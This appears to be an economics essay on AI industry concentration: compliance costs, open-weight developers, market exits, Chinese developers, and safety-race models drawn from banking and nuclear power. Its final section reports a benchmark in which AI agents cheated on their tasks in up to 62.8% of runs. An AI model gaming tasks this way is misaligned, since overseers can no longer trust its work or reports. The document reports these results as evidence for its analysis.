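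Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until none can recover its fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra warned that such losses could end in a shake-out, as happened with earlier digital platforms. They also noted that rising costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, but the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

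So far the leaders' revenue has kept up with their costs. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

Some challengers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that built its own models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising development costs played an important part. The European and American frontier laws took effect only later, so computing costs are a better explanation for these exits than AI rules.

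As of December 2026, the developers at or near the frontier fall into roughly four groups. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, but a model with closed weights is available only through the services of its developer or the developer's partners.

| Position | Developers | Country | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest public models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | Closed for their best models |
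| Similar resources, weaker models | xAI (now part of SpaceX), Meta | United States | xAI mostly closed, Meta open for its Llama models |
| Some months behind | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | China | Mostly open |
| Further behind | Mistral | France | Some open, some closed |

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. Three have the best models. Five had the most computing power in late 2025, though Epoch AI estimates that together they used less than half of the world's supply. A dozen developers, seven of them American and one European, have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026).

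Firms with enough money could still enter the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third in the world. It has since fallen behind the leaders. The Chinese group's progress is the larger change since 2023, when none of its members could match GPT-4.

### Estimates of compliance costs

Most estimates of what AI rules cost concern ordinary products. The European Commission estimates the extra cost of complying with the AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). High-risk systems include software for hiring, education and health care. The estimate does not cover the separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

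Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that American firms will bear most of the Act's compliance costs because they supply most of Europe's AI. She does not estimate the amount. She also says Chinese firms face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. But much of the cost does not grow with sales, so a Chinese developer with few European customers would pay more per customer, unless it stayed out of Europe.

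Studies of other regulation suggest a rough range for what a large developer might spend on compliance. Trebbi and colleagues' upper figure for the average American firm is 3.3% of staff costs. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent $96 million in 2025, or 1% of its expenses. At 5% to 10% of revenue, IFAC's doubtful survey figure for banks, it would have spent $225 million to $450 million, but banks have many more rules to follow than AI developers.

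The cost of outside evaluation is especially uncertain because nobody has yet paid for an audit under the Illinois law. The evaluator's fee may also be the smaller part of the cost, since developers have to supply computing power for the tests, prepare secure access, and assign engineers familiar with the model to answer questions.

### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a developer must follow ten sets of rules, and complying with each costs $50 million a year. The total of $500 million is 5% of a $10 billion annual budget and 50% of a $1 billion one.

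The first budget is close to Anthropic's in 2025, and the second is more than either Chinese developer was spending. The table uses real budgets instead of these round ones, with the Chinese firms' 2025 expenses scaled up to a full year, and shows the results for several levels of compliance cost.

| Assumed yearly cost per regime | Total for ten regimes | Anthropic ($9.7 billion) | Z.ai ($624 million) | MiniMax ($419 million) |
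|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500 million | 5% | 80% | 119% |
| $5 million | $50 million | 0.5% | 8% | 12% |
| $5 million for the first, $0.5 million for each of the others | $9.5 million | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| €40,400, the Commission's upper figure for a high-risk system | about $0.5 million | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The $50 million figure is almost certainly too high for the frontier laws now in force. It would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each in every regime, or 1,000 people in all, while MiniMax's entire staff cost about $64 million a year. The Commission's figure is too low because it covers simpler products. The third row is probably the most realistic of the four, since the frontier laws have mostly the same requirements and a developer can reuse most of its work. On that assumption, differences between the rules account for $4.5 million of the $9.5 million,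 and the other $5 million is the cost of having any such rule.

Compliance also takes a smaller share of the leading firms' budgets as those budgets grow. A $500 million compliance bill would have exceeded Anthropic's entire computing spending in 2023. The same bill would be a little over 1% of a year's computing spending at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Contradictory rules would cost more, but a developer that had to train a second version of a model would not have to repeat all its experiments. By Denain and Wu's estimates, repeating every final training run would have cost OpenAI about $500 million in 2024, or a tenth of its spending on research computing. For MiniMax it would have been about $32 million, or almost a quarter. These figures exclude the cost of testing and maintaining two versions.

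### Where compliance could still decide entry

#### Challengers a step behind

A firm can get close to the frontier for much less than it costs to lead. It can learn from published research which ideas work, or train on a leading model's answers. Bornstein and Bedi credit DeepSeek with matching frontier models at a fraction of the cost after American export controls limited its access to chips. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research computing. That share was 22.6% at MiniMax but only 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

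A cheap challenger can still face the EU's full requirements. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $25 million, assuming that each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that training achieves 25% of that speed, and that a chip rents for $2.25 an hour. The run would take about 11 million chip-hours. If training achieves between 15% and 35% of peak speed and rent is between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, the cost ranges from $12 million to $56 million.

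If that run is 10% to 23% of the firm's research computing, as at the three companies, the firm spends roughly $110 million to $260 million a year on it, which makes it about the size of MiniMax or Z.ai. Compliance costs of $9.5 million would be 4% to 9% of that spending, which is unlikely to stop the firm but might force it to drop several experiments. Compliance costs of $50 million could determine whether the firm goes ahead.

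As under the GDPR, the maximum fine is heaviest relative to revenue for small developers. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). €15 million is more than a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. Large diversified companies object that the Act bases the maximum fine on all their revenue. Nagrath notes that Microsoft's AI business made up less than 5% of its total.

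Korinek and Vipra point out that the EU's requirement for developers to disclose more about their models' abilities and limits could help smaller competitors understand the models they compete with. But they also expect the documentation and risk management duties to burden small firms most.

#### Developers that release open weights

A company that runs its own model can block a user, add a filter for one country or withdraw the model altogether, but it has none of these controls over other people's copies once it has published the weights. It also can't see how they use those copies, so it may hear about an incident only from the news.

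Differing rules are therefore harder for open developers to manage. They have to make the one version they publish comply everywhere, or accept that people will use it where it does not. If a law made the developer responsible for everything users later did, even a very large legal department could not ensure compliance.

Open developers also earn less from each user, because others can run the model without paying them. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes its money from advertising. A startup without another business has less revenue to cover the same compliance costs.

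*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 warning that restrictions on open weights would leave AI in too few hands. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in open models, because customers who run them need chips and data centres. The warning is still plausible, because most of the developers just behind the leaders publish their weights. But it is about how strict the rules are, not whether they are compatible. A single worldwide ban on open weights would exclude more of these developers than a patchwork of rules would.

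Governments may have good reason to restrict some open models anyway. Korinek and Vipra favour open release to preserve competition, but accept that it would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe safety risks.

#### Firms that cannot afford to wait

As with export licences, delay can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $29 million a month more than it earned. If a new model started bringing in revenue three months late, a firm in that position would need another $87 million from investors, about nine times the $9.5 million compliance bill.

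Its model would also age during a delay. The four leaders of November 2024 had all updated their best models within three months, so a delay of that length could make a new model look outdated at release. Anthropic's computing budget has been growing about fourfold a year, so it doubles during a six-month delay.

A late release costs large developers more money in absolute terms, but they can make better use of the delay. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one. A rule that delays public release does not interrupt this loop. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, such self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan. A challenger can also use its unreleased model internally if it can still pay its staff and rent chips.

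The European Commission can restrict access to a model, so a cautious developer may hold one back until it knows what the Commission will accept, even though the EU does not require approval before each release. Separate regimes can soften the effect of this delay, because the developer can start earning money elsewhere while it waits. That helps little if its best customers are in Europe, or if customers that operate in many countries want one supplier everywhere.

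### Whether a firm that can fund a model can fund lawyers

The leading firms can afford to comply with incompatible rules. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing can hire lawyers in every country that regulates AI. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the $500 million annual bill for 262 years. Most firms that join the leaders will also start with a lot of money, as xAI did.

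The reply is weaker for a challenger that has to raise its money in stages. Its investors look at what it will earn if it succeeds, not at the share of its budget spent on compliance. If competition keeps prices close to running costs, a modest extra fixed cost can remove much of the expected profit. Anthropic's margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.8 billion, and one quarter's share of a $500 million compliance bill, $125 million, would have taken 7% of it. MiniMax was already losing money, so any compliance cost would have increased its losses.

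Although lawyers can file the same report in four places, they cannot recall published weights or speed up an investigation.

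## Market exits and protected national developers

AI rules that differ between countries burden a firm that wants to sell everywhere, but they can help one that sells mainly at home. If foreign developers leave a country because its rules conflict with those elsewhere, a local developer may win their customers and use the income to build its own models.

In a hypothetical case, three developers sell in two equally large markets, North and South. Firms 1 and 2 are from North and each have 40% of both markets. Firm 3 is from South and has 20% of both. The two governments then adopt contradictory rules, and each firm stays only in its home market. Firms 1 and 2 split North equally. Firm 3 splits South equally with Firm 4, a new local developer that previously could not have won enough customers from the established firms.

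| | HHI before | HHI after |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| South | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| Worldwide | 3,600 | 2,500 |

Buyers in each market now have two suppliers instead of three, but the world has four developers instead of three.

Protection can sustain two developers in each market only if half of a market's profit covers the cost of developing a frontier model. Suppose two markets each yield $2 billion a year in operating profit before development costs, and two firms split each market equally. Each firm earns $1 billion, so all four survive if development costs each of them $700 million a year. If it costs $1.5 billion, each market can support only one developer. If it costs $2.5 billion, neither market can support any, although a firm that sold in both could still make a profit. As development costs rise, fewer countries are large enough for protection to work.

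### Who left, and why

In none of the cases that Fritz and Giardini cite, those of OpenAI, Meta and Apple, did obeying one country's law mean breaking another's.

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese programmers could often reach its models through its API, which lets other software use them. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them that it would block this access from 9 July. It gave no reason. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, suggests that it may have worried about hackers, Chinese firms training on its models' answers, or future US controls. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that no government had forced the decision. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses through its own cloud service, which is further evidence that the law did not require OpenAI to leave.

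China's rules would have kept OpenAI out of the consumer market anyway. By March 2024, Chinese authorities had approved 117 language models for public use, none of them foreign, according to Digitimes. OpenAI's API cutoff had little effect, according to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, because many Chinese companies ran their OpenAI-based services on websites abroad.

Local developers still saw an opportunity, and nearly ten of them offered discounts to OpenAI's former users, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports. Baidu also made its best model free for the first time. Foreign phone makers needed local suppliers too. Samsung used Google's Gemini in most countries and Baidu's model in China. Lu compares this with 2010, when Google withdrew its search engine from China and Baidu's share of searches rose from under 60% to over 70%.

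In June 2024, Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without those posts it could offer only "a second-rate experience" (Baker 2024, *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*). In July it also decided to withhold a model that handles images as well as text, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

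The wording of the law cannot fully explain that second decision, because Meta planned to release the same model in Britain, which has similar data protection law, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Uncertainty about enforcement is a better explanation, and it fits later events. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities published common criteria for training AI on personal data. Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, nine months after the pause, and Meta planned to start training on 27 May. By then it had added filters to protect personal data and an easier way for users to object, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025).

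Apple has delayed AI products in the EU twice. In June 2024 it postponed Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms (DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024)). The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that European iPhones and iPads would not get its new assistant, Siri AI.

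The DMA requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to a phone's functions as its own assistant. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that this would let any assistant read messages and make purchases without adequate safeguards. Apple had proposed introducing a secure intermediary for rival assistants over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. A Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from launching Siri AI in the EU and that the company had merely asked for an exemption (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

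Both accounts can be true. The DMA allows Siri AI but requires Apple to give rivals access to the same functions, and Apple would rather wait than launch on those terms. Apple planned to offer Siri AI on European Macs, which this duty does not cover, so the DMA is probably the real reason for the delay. Apple may also be bargaining. Van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman saw the delay as pressure on the Commission and expected in October 2026 that it would last at least another five months.

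It is easier for a company to threaten to leave a market than to leave it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the EU's planned AI Act that "if we can't comply we will cease operating", according to DW, but OpenAI stayed in the EU.

Governments have also acted against Chinese developers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea from February to April while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. Such measures can remove an app, but they don't stop anyone from using open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models. Much of this use is hard to trace because companies adapt and rename the models. A national ban on a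 Chinese app may therefore win little business for local developers.

### Whether a closed market produced China's developers

China is the main example of a large market that the leading American developers do not serve directly, and it has several developers close to the frontier. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

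Most estimates of the gap compare the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, with the best closed ones. The table combines findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with those in *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
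| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably more accurate, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. The House report cites a somewhat smaller gap in cybersecurity. An American developer found that the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the overall gap could reach nine months.

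A lag of four to ten months is short enough to count several Chinese firms as near the frontier, but it is much less clear whether protection put them there.

In the example, sales to protected customers pay for the models, but in China they haven't so far. In the 2025 accounts described earlier, MiniMax's revenue covered 17% of its expenses and Z.ai's covered 9%. Investors may have accepted such losses because they expected a protected market to pay off later, but the market is also crowded. China had 117 approved models by early 2024, unlike a country where foreign exits leave buyers with one or two suppliers.

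State support is another explanation. The House report describes state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing that help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment and want the United States to build alternatives, so they have reason to stress Beijing's role. Still, outside money must have covered the losses in the two firms' accounts.

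Chinese developers have also learned from the companies they are supposedly protected from, through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The House report says that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale, and that much of their apparent progress depends on this. That would help explain how they stay close to American developers despite US chip controls and much smaller computing budgets. But distillation cannot fully explain this, because a firm still needs skilled researchers to turn another model's answers into a good model of its own.

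To the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation, the worldwide count overstates how many developers can advance the frontier on their own. Ahmed names export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons the gap may widen.

Foreign markets also matter to Chinese developers. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, says that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, and that wide use abroad helps them improve their models. Developers around the world had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. If other countries adopted rules that open-weight models could not meet, Chinese developers would lose some of the reach they cannot get at home.

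OpenAI's absence from a country is not enough to create a frontier developer there. The company blocks Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, but only China has one. China has a larger market, more researchers and more government and investor money to spend than the other three. Its leaders also want domestic models for security reasons, and would even if every country's AI rules were identical.

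### National developers elsewhere

Europe has kept its market open to American models, and its leading developer, Mistral, is further behind than the Chinese firms. A lack of funding explains this more simply than a lack of protection does. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) quotes figures from a 2024 report by Mario Draghi showing that American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17% and European companies 6%. Draghi pointed to poor commercialization of research and a European market still too divided for startups to grow large, rather than a shortage of scientific talent. If he is right, dividing the world market further is unlikely to help European developers.

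The American companies' delays in Europe also left little room for a local developer, because they affected only some products. A local developer gains a protected market only if most of its strong foreign rivals leave. While Meta AI was unavailable, Europeans could use ChatGPT or Gemini. Siri AI relies on Google's Gemini models, so Google may lose some business while it is absent from European iPhones, but Google and OpenAI still offer their own apps in Europe.

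Other governments support national developers without shutting out foreign ones. India's Sarvam and Canada's Cohere have both received public support, and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists models from both among the open-weight releases of early 2026. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and a smaller model may serve Indian languages well, but such developers do not yet add to the number of firms at the frontier.

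### Rules aimed at large American firms

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which receives funding from large technology companies, argues that foreign rules help Chinese developers by weakening American ones. Its May 2026 report, *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, says Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), equal to a year's work by 355 engineers. The DMA applies to five American companies but only one Chinese service. American firms have also paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

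These figures show that the rules fall mainly on American firms, but they do not show that Chinese developers gain much as a result. Meta employed about 67,000 people, so 355 engineers were roughly half a percent of its staff. Comparing fines with imports also means little, because GDPR fines depend on how companies handle personal data, and American platforms hold a great deal of it.

ITIF's best evidence of Chinese gains is a RAND study, which found that Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries, where the DMA does not apply. The release of a cheap, capable model explains such a sudden rise better than European regulation does.

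ITIF's complaint is nearly the opposite of that of startup investors, who say differing rules spare large firms. Both may be right, but about different laws. A rule on hiring tools can apply to a company of three people, while the DMA covers only the largest platforms and could help their smaller competitors.

Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes that case for the DMA. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it cannot compete, however good its model is. On Android phones, Google has reserved important functions for Gemini, such as opening when the user holds down the home button and carrying out tasks in other apps. In April 2026 the Commission drafted measures that would require Google to open these functions to rivals free of charge. Scott Morton expects this to prevent Google from dominating AI assistants as it came to dominate search,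 and to attract AI startups to Europe.

The measures might do more to preserve competition among American developers than to create a European developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have strong models and could use the new access as soon as it opens. Preserving that competition would still count against the claim that differing rules favour concentration, because the United States has no comparable law.

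The Commission made the measures binding in July 2026, and Google has until 2027 to comply, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*, which doubts that the Commission has the capacity to supervise them well. If supervision is weak, rivals may gain little from the access the measures grant them. Meanwhile, as Markeviciute (2026) points out in *The EU's DMA*, a growing number of companies are delaying or withholding products in the EU, so Europeans already get these products late or not at all.

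## Whether fewer developers would take more care over safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. With fewer rivals, that risk is smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this trade-off between speed and safety, and adds that developers don't bear much of the harm their systems cause to other people. If competition is the main reason developers take too little care over safety, a more concentrated industry could be safer.

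### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

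A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's ability, including its own, so each expects to win with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

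s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win, so each worries less about the danger of its own AI. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

The model also covers teams that know their own ability and teams that know everyone's. The table applies its formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, where μ = 2 means the range of abilities is twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all precautions.

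| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the danger rises with the number of teams. It also tends to rise when teams know more, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

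Adding teams can instead lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Assumptions that change the result

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also let luck affect the outcome. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them. Learning about a rival can also lead competitors to compete less, if they discover that they are far apart.

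In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also choose their precautions only once, so none can respond to another's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will want to follow. If they find out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster. Information about a rival's actions therefore makes restraint possible in this model, although information about a rival's ability made the one-shot race worse.

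In this model, two firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, so a monopolist is at least as cautious. In several versions of the model, the difference is small. Going from two developers to one might therefore do little for safety if the two could already monitor each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and at levels in between either outcome is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, finding that players race however bad the shared disaster would be if the winner's advantage is large enough. A firm's choice depends on whether its restraint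 would change its rival's behaviour. If the rival will continue anyway, a firm that pauses still faces the risk of disaster and also gives up the chance to win.

The number of developers also matters less if they have enough money for both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms and may be positive when there are few. Dziuda suggested in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

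*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a common limit on research. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. When three developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the same three developers share the limit, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, and Gan chose some inputs so that the modeled race would match that scenario. Still, the comparison shows how a rule could reduce danger without reducing the number of developers.

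Gan also found that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real developers keep some work private and publish the rest late, so open models may not have this effect.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI systems too late as well as too early. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. If the first to release wins many customers and tests are informative, both may release too early. If tests reveal little and the two systems have similar flaws, each firm may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn from what goes wrong.

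People under pressure may not behave as any of these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This suggests that even a market with only two firms might be dangerous if one falls behind the other. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They also did not vary the number of competitors, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of concentration.

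### What a firm without rivals might neglect

A lone developer would have no rivals to race, but it might still release unsafe models. Choi and colleagues point out that even a monopolist bears only a share of the harm from a failure and receives only a share of the benefit from a success. Its interests match society's only if the two shares are equal.

Suppose a monopolist would earn $2 billion from a model that works and pay $1 billion in damages for one that fails. If it had to decide immediately, it would expect to profit from releasing the model whenever the chance of failure was below 67%. Now suppose customers would gain another $4 billion from a working model, and the public would suffer another $10 billion in harm from a failed one. Society would gain on average only if the chance of failure were below 35%.

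Customers can discipline a careless developer by switching to a competitor, as a hospital might if it found a model unreliable. Evaluators can also show that a failure was avoidable if a competitor's model passed the same test. With only one developer, customers and evaluators would find it harder to tell a careless mistake from a limit of the technology.

A firm's mistake also affects more people when everyone relies on that firm. If ten equally popular models each had an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had a flaw, but only about a 1 in 16,000 chance that half or more of users were affected at once. If everyone used one of these models, there would be a 5% chance of a flaw affecting all of them. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but hospitals and banks would find it much harder to cope with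 a flaw that affected everyone at once.

Having ten developers would give less protection against a flaw in any one model if they all trained on similar data with similar methods, because their models might share the flaw. It would give no protection to services that all run on the same model.

### Banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that a bank with little competition expects large future profits and takes care not to lose them by failing. More competition reduces those profits, so the bank has less to lose from a gamble. American deposit insurance increased the incentive to gamble because it charged careful and careless banks the same rate.

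In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk rose as the value of staying in business fell. But deregulation and economic shocks changed many other things in American banking during those years.

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) called the evidence "mixed" and described an effect in the opposite direction. Banks with few competitors can charge higher interest, which leads borrowers to choose riskier projects, so more loans default. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008) added that higher interest also gives banks more income from the loans that don't default. In their model, which included both effects, banks were generally least likely to fail at a moderate level of competition.

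*Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) compared banks in many countries. It measured market power by how far a bank's prices exceeded its costs, and stability by how far its profits could fall before wiping out its capital, relative to how much they usually varied. Banks with more market power were more stable on average. In a typical case, a one-standard-deviation fall in market power reduced the stability score by 20%. But the relationship varied greatly between countries, and in some, banks with more market power were less stable, according to the researchers' VoxEU article, also titled *Bank competition and stability*. Competition reduced stability more where deposit insurance was generous, among other conditions.

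Keeley's argument applies fairly well to AI. A developer that expects years of high profits has more to lose from a disaster than one about to run out of money, at least if the disaster would ruin the developer responsible. The argument about borrowers has no obvious equivalent in AI, so the finding that moderate competition is safest for banks is weak evidence about how many AI developers would be safest.

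### Nuclear power plants

Around 2001, American electricity companies sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. The old owners had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new ones had to sell power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales.

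According to Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics, unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold plants, even though the plants generated more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, which matters most.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the study, using unplanned emergency shutdowns, and corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that market competition did not visibly make the plants more dangerous.

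A few companies were also buying many of the reactors, so the plants came to have fewer owners just as they faced more competition on price. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Hausman attributes the improvement to the large sums a plant loses while it is shut down for being unsafe. This incentive depends on a regulator willing to close the plant. AI developers often have the opposite incentive, because testing delays sales and an unsafe model can stay on the market. The American order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 19 days in June 2026 shows that a government can give developers an incentive like the plant owner's. Hausman also warns that the result might not hold for a plant close to shutting for good, because its owner has little reason to pay for repairs. A struggling AI developer could be in the same position.

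### Whether larger AI developers are safer

If larger AI developers took more care, the largest should have the best safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came first, although none got more than a C+. The other five, including Meta, which is far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI, got a D or lower. The index partly grades published policies, which companies with many staff can produce more easily. It is also a year old and predates all the models in the table below.

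The security startup Gray Swan measured behaviour more directly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), running AI agents through 25 scenarios and recording how often they cheated on their tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

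A developer's size is evidently a poor guide to how its models behave. Google had the same money and rivals when it made both of its models, but one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, which may be harder to train well or may get less attention. xAI has far more money than most challengers, yet Grok cheated in about half its runs.

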